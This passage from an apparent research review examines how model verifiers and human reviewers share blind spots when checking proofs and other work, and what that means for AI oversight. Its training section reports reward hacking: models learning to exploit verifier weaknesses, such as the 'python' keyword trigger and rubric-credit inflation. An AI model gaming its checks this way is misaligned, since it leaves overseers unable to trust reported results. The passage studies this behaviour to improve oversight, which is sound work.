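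Human graders and a model judge can also agree that a proof is wrong but disagree about the error. On a problem about cycles of even length, two of the experts said that four of the models had invented or misstated a theorem, while GPT-4o said that the failures came from using an unsuitable method. If the experts and GPT-4o both rejected a proof, a comparison of their verdicts would count the error as caught by both, even if GPT-4o had never noticed the false theorem.

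### Errors that models share with each other

Models often agree more with each other than with people. Ospanov and colleagues had 14 models grade the olympiad proofs with planted errors, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The models' grades correlated at 0.64 on average with each other and at 0.50 with the experts' grades. The strongest reasoning models' grades typically correlated above 0.7 with each other.

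The models could produce this pattern by missing the same errors, but also by applying the marking scheme in the same way. Without the scheme and the reference solution, the models' average correlation with each other fell to 0.44, only slightly above their 0.39 with the experts, so much of their agreement depended on that material. The models also aren't an especially close group, since the two experts' grades correlated at 0.89.

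*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap, after accounting for the agreement that comes from both being accurate. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong solvers are more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model family.

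Tan and colleagues found that 38.8% of the synthetic images fooled all four models, compared with the 9.9% expected if each model missed images at random at its average rate of 56%. This comparison can overstate how much the models share, because some generators fooled every model most of the time. Each model missed at least 86% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro's generator, but 5% or fewer of those from Qwen's.

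Multiplying the four models' miss rates within each generator, then averaging over the six generators, gives an expected joint miss rate of about 29%. Roughly two-thirds of the excess over 9.9% therefore comes from generators that were hard for all the models. The remaining third comes from the models' tendency to miss the same individual images.

A similar correction would matter for proofs. If two verifiers both miss most unjustified leaps but few false identities, they will share many misses even if the particular leaps each one misses are unrelated. A second verifier would then still catch some of the leaps the first missed, but it would help much less if both tended to miss the same ones.

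### Errors that human labels hide

Many of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, so they cannot detect some of the errors that humans and verifiers both miss. Suppose a set of solutions contains 100 wrong steps, and the human labellers catch 80 and mark the other 20 as correct. A verifier that accepts those 20 is scored as correct on all of them, even though it missed the same errors as the labellers. A verifier that catches ten of them is scored as making ten false rejections.

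When people label the errors in a benchmark, every miss it records is an error that people caught. This biases the evidence towards the view that people and models fail differently. In RealMath-Eval, for example, an error that both the expert and Gemini overlooked would appear as a correct step on which they agreed. The second grader's results show that two people can apply a marking scheme consistently, but both could still overlook the same flaw.

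ProcessBench required three annotators to agree. This protects against one person's lapse, but all three can still miss the same error if it is plausible enough.

Planted errors avoid part of the difficulty because researchers know where they put them. PRMBench still relies on human labels for the rest of each solution, since Song and colleagues started from PRM800K solutions that people had marked as completely correct. If the labellers missed an error in one of these solutions, PRMBench counts that step as correct. Someone must also think of an error before planting it, so the method may leave out the errors that people are worst at imagining.

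An answer key, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, can expose an error that every human reader missed, but only if the error changes the final answer. It doesn't identify the wrong step, and it can't help with proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

Another approach is to test a model on errors that come to light later. GPT-5.4 mini caught about 60% of the errors that authors later disclosed in the research papers Barkallah and colleagues collected, and missed about 40%. These results fill in the lower row of the two-by-two table, but only for these authors and this small model.

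A model can therefore catch many errors that the authors missed. To tell whether its misses overlap with theirs more than chance would predict, we would need to know how often it misses errors that the authors found and corrected before posting. If it missed only 10% of those, the overlap would be large. If it missed 40%, the same share as it missed of the errors left in the posted papers, the two sets of misses would be unrelated. The posted papers don't contain the corrected errors, so they can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

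## What shared and separate misses mean for oversight

When a person and a verifier both check a piece of work, only the errors they both miss get through. The number of these errors depends on how much the two checkers' misses overlap, and this overlap can matter more than how accurate either checker is.

### Why overlap can outweigh accuracy

Suppose a person and a verifier each miss 30% of errors, and work passes only if neither objects. If their misses are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get through. More generally,

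joint miss rate = a × b + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, with 0 meaning no relation. With both rates at 30%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. More than twice as many errors now escape, although neither checker has become any worse.

If a different verifier misses only 15% of errors, but its misses still have a correlation of 0.5 with the person's, 12.7% of errors get past both. That is more than the 9% that get past both when the verifier misses twice as many errors but misses them independently of the person. Someone who chooses a verifier by its benchmark score alone may therefore choose the wrong one.

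Differences between types of error can create overlap even if the checkers have nothing else in common. Suppose one error in ten is a missing case, and the person and the verifier each miss 90% of those. For their overall miss rates to stay at 30%, they must each miss about 23.3% of the other errors. If their misses are independent within each type, the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.233² ≈ 0.081 + 0.049 = 0.13

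About 13% of errors now escape both the verifier and the human graders, and missing cases account for more than 60% of these. Missing cases make up only about 2% of the errors that at least one of them catches, so anyone reviewing past caught errors would think missing cases too rare to bother with.

### People helped by model critics

The hope is that people and models make different mistakes, so each can catch what the other misses. In the small mathematical comparison by Zhu and colleagues, people and models agreed on mistakes only somewhat more often than chance, which gives this some support. Whether the two do better together is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly outside mathematics.

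OpenAI ran two of the early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. For one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time when they could also read eight critiques from the model. The writers of the summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the labellers weren't simply agreeing with every critique they read.

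Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out, which is encouraging because checkers often miss omissions. But the model could compare the summary with the full passage, and a proof checker has no such source text.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. However, the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. They mostly filtered out its false alarms, so they probably also missed the bugs that it missed.

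The same researchers had CriticGPT review answers that one person had rated flawless. When it objected, reviewers who read its critique found a substantial problem in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, but CriticGPT did find errors that a person had missed.

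Both experiments used models that are long out of date, and newer results are mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt-collection filings meet a court's requirements. With the assistant's citations, reviewers worked faster and made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt. Reviewers can look up the answers to these questions in the file, which presumably makes bad advice easy to reject.

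*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies across many tasks, in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78.0%.

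Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their mistakes had been unrelated. On the held-out questions, people's mistakes correlated at 0.41 with the models', while the mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. Either model was therefore better paired with a person than with the other model. The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which both people and models often fail, so the possible gain may be smaller on other tasks.

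The possible gain shrank when people saw the model's suggestions. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. By my calculation from those figures, the share of questions both got wrong rose from 22% to nearly 28%.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% with the suggestions), because the raters did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the raters had stopped correcting the model. The results were much the same with a different kind of help, in which Gemini split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so they can't prove that the help caused the change.

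They also could not find a good rule for deciding whose answer to use. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. They think it is worth testing two changes, asking for the person's own judgment before showing any advice and showing evidence without the model's verdict. Both would keep the person's misses separate from the model's.

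People who work alongside AI agents over a longer period can still catch some of the agents' errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person ran three experiments with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. The person caught 12% of the subordinate agents' recorded errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the other. A record like this contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out any that both the person and the agents missed.

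### What happens when a model trains against its verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. The worry is that a model rewarded whenever the verifier approves will learn to produce whatever gets approved, including errors the verifier misses.

Suppose a model writes 100 wrong solutions, 90 with algebra slips and 10 with missing cases, and the verifier accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the missing cases. It rewards nine solutions of each kind. Missing cases are a tenth of the errors but half of the rewarded ones, so training makes them a larger share of the model's errors. If human reviewers overlook missing cases too, the share of errors that both checkers miss rises, even though neither checker's accuracy on either type has changed.

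Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, most of them about training on tasks with checkable answers. They separate random errors, which strike correct or incorrect answers regardless of what else is in them, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. For random errors, theory predicts that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

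J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A verifier that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones has a J of 0.5, so a model trained with it should still learn in the right direction, at about half the speed. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

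Systematic false acceptances are far more damaging if the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's rate of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Similarly, when researchers used a PRM to reward whole solutions, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

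By that standard, a blind spot for omissions looks dangerous, since leaving something out is one of the easiest things for a model to learn. But this is an inference, because most of the triggers in these studies were words, symbols or formats rather than gaps in reasoning. Also, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a verifier decided which points the answer had covered. One set of runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel. If the verifier credited a point and all three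 rejected it, the credit counted as wrong.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the points for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak verifier, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it treated an unstated point as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

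Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from rubric checking, not from one model's weaknesses. But the figures are shares of misses, not miss rates. If the models in the two sets of runs wrote similar answers, equal shares would mean the stronger verifier reduced every type of miss by about the same factor, as the leniency view predicts.

Both verifiers gave roughly 70% of their wrong credits to answers that left out something the rubric required. Rubrics mostly list what an answer must include, so omissions were always likely to account for most wrong credits. But a developer who used the weak verifier as a backup for the strong one would be adding a checker that fails on the same kind of answer. The count excludes errors that the whole panel missed.

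### Which misses each remedy can reach

Remedies for missed errors differ mainly in whether they reach the misses that checkers share:

| Remedy | Misses it can reach | Misses it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | Errors a model notices only sometimes | Errors it never notices | Extra computing, some false rejections |
| Another model family | Errors peculiar to one family | Errors most models share | Extra computing, some false rejections |
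| Restructured proofs | Conflicts between distant lines | Faults that the rewriting hides | Many more model calls |
| Code | Wrong sums and counts | A wrong choice of what to count | False rejections over format |
| Formal proof checking | Gaps and slips inside the proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the question | Translation |
| Targeted expert review | Types that the usual checkers miss | Types nobody has identified | Expert time |

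The simplest remedy to try is running the verifier several times on each proof. Kong and colleagues had their trained verifier check each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if it passed every check. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Removing about a third of the misses for two extra false rejections per 100 valid proofs is a good trade-off, although the test had only 94 proofs.

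If the eight passes had been independent, the verifier would have accepted almost no invalid proofs, but also only about 19% of the valid ones (0.814⁸). The passes evidently agreed most of the time, which is why the rule rejected few additional valid proofs but still let through 15% of the invalid ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that adding votes from the same model soon stopped helping.

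Changing the model family helps somewhat more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product labels for online shops, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. With those correlations, two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would both miss about 20% of errors if they came from the same family and 16% if they came from different ones, still well above the 9% for independent checkers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

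A larger panel runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more similar judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

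### Checking smaller pieces

Restructuring changes what the verifier looks at, so it can expose errors that the same model would miss on every ordinary pass. For example, the modular proofs that Barkallah and colleagues tested helped GPT-5.5 find more of the errors that referees had found in the First Proof problems, and 77% of its objections were right, against 76% for an ordinary reading. On the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, eight modular checks raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof than eight ordinary ones.

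The main drawback of rewriting proofs is the extra computation. When the researchers moved to a more expensive model, they rewrote each proof only once and reused the result to save money. The rewrite can also be unfaithful to the original, since a model that tidies up an argument might fill in a gap it should have exposed. The researchers added an optional step that compares the two versions and repairs discrepancies.

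Nie and colleagues split the work differently. One model call reviews the solution and its parts and proposes possible errors. Another then decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This approach assumes that judging a specific proposed error is easier than finding one.

The comparison allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, so a method couldn't score well just by rejecting more of everything. On research-level proofs, voting with GPT-OSS-120B rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions. Proposing possible errors and then validating them rejected 58.0%, and training the validator raised this to 62.3%. Across the benchmarks, this method reduced the number of invalid solutions left for experts by 46% on average, or by 57% with the trained validator.

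These gains can save a lot of labour when good solutions are rare. If one solution in 100 is valid, an expert would read about 68 solutions for each valid one found using the voting method, and about 40 using the trained validator. The saving depends on setting the threshold well, which requires some solutions whose validity is already known.

In all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it, the method also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. A verifier that works differently can evidently catch errors that get past a strong developer's own checks, but this result doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

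### Code and formal proof

Running code is the natural way to catch miscounts. A short program could list every sequence in the ball problem and count the ones that leave the bags matching. But someone still has to specify what the program should count. If a model writes the program from the same misreading that produced the error, the program's count will match the wrong answer.

Programs also miss certain kinds of errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four set-ups that compare a model's final answer with the correct one. One accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, which is 1 when the correct number is 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for measurements but not for counting problems, which need an exact answer.

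Programs that check final answers sometimes reject correct ones. When correct answers were rewritten without changing their meaning, the best set-up accepted 95.2% and the worst 53.8%. For one widely used set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A person would rarely make these mistakes, so people and programs should rarely misjudge the same final answer. Xin didn't test code that checks individual steps.

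Formal proof checking catches the most kinds of error, since a program such as Lean rejects unjustified leaps, missing cases and wrong sums. But it can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

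Formal checking therefore moves the risk from a long proof to a short statement. A person can read the statement closely, but may misread the problem in the same way as the model that translated it. The main difficulty is translation, which Barkallah and colleagues say takes months or years of expert effort for research mathematics. AI agents have made the work much faster, but some fields still lack the formal definitions it needs.

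### Aiming expert review

Expert time helps most where the other checkers are weakest. In the earlier example, a person and a verifier each miss 90% of missing-case errors, and 13% of all errors get past both. If a checklist helped the person miss only 30% of missing-case errors, the person's overall miss rate would fall from 30% to 24%, and the joint miss rate would fall from 13% to 7.6%. If the same drop in the person's overall miss rate came from catching more errors of other kinds, the joint miss rate would fall only to 11.6%.

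A little evidence suggests that targeting matters in training too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned from its own majority answers, with correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, a flawless check at every tenth training step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse took a check at every second step, and few developers could afford experts that often.

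A developer would also need to know which error types to target. VerifierBench gives no miss rates by type, so the developer would have to guess them or measure them with planted errors. Experts told to look for gaps may also object to harmless ones, as GPT-5.5 did, and an author or another expert then has to spend time answering each objection.

### Work without checkable answers

Joint misses can be calculated the same way in any subject, but the miss rates measured in mathematics probably don't carry over. Most experiments on step verifiers use problems with an agreed answer, or proofs on which experts usually agree. A business plan or a policy analysis often has no agreed answer, and experts often disagree about it. Without an agreed list of errors, nobody can count the ones that everyone missed. Even Shi and colleagues, who wanted realistic oversight tasks, kept only those with reliable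 reference answers.

Outside mathematics and software, code can still check the figures in a report, but formal proof is of little use. Repeated passes and additional models can be used on any text, but most shared misses remain. Barkallah and colleagues expect that splitting an argument into premises and conclusions would also help in the empirical sciences, but they tested it only on mathematics.

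One warning sign can be measured without an answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less probability their model assigned to a good answer when it wasn't given the rubric than when it was. This gap closely tracked the reference panel's scores during training, and with the weak verifier it stopped shrinking at around the time real improvement stopped. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which errors the model had learned.

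Outside mathematics, the standard may also be incomplete. Even with the strong verifier, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The verifier was mostly right about which points the answers covered, so a more accurate one would have rewarded much the same answers.
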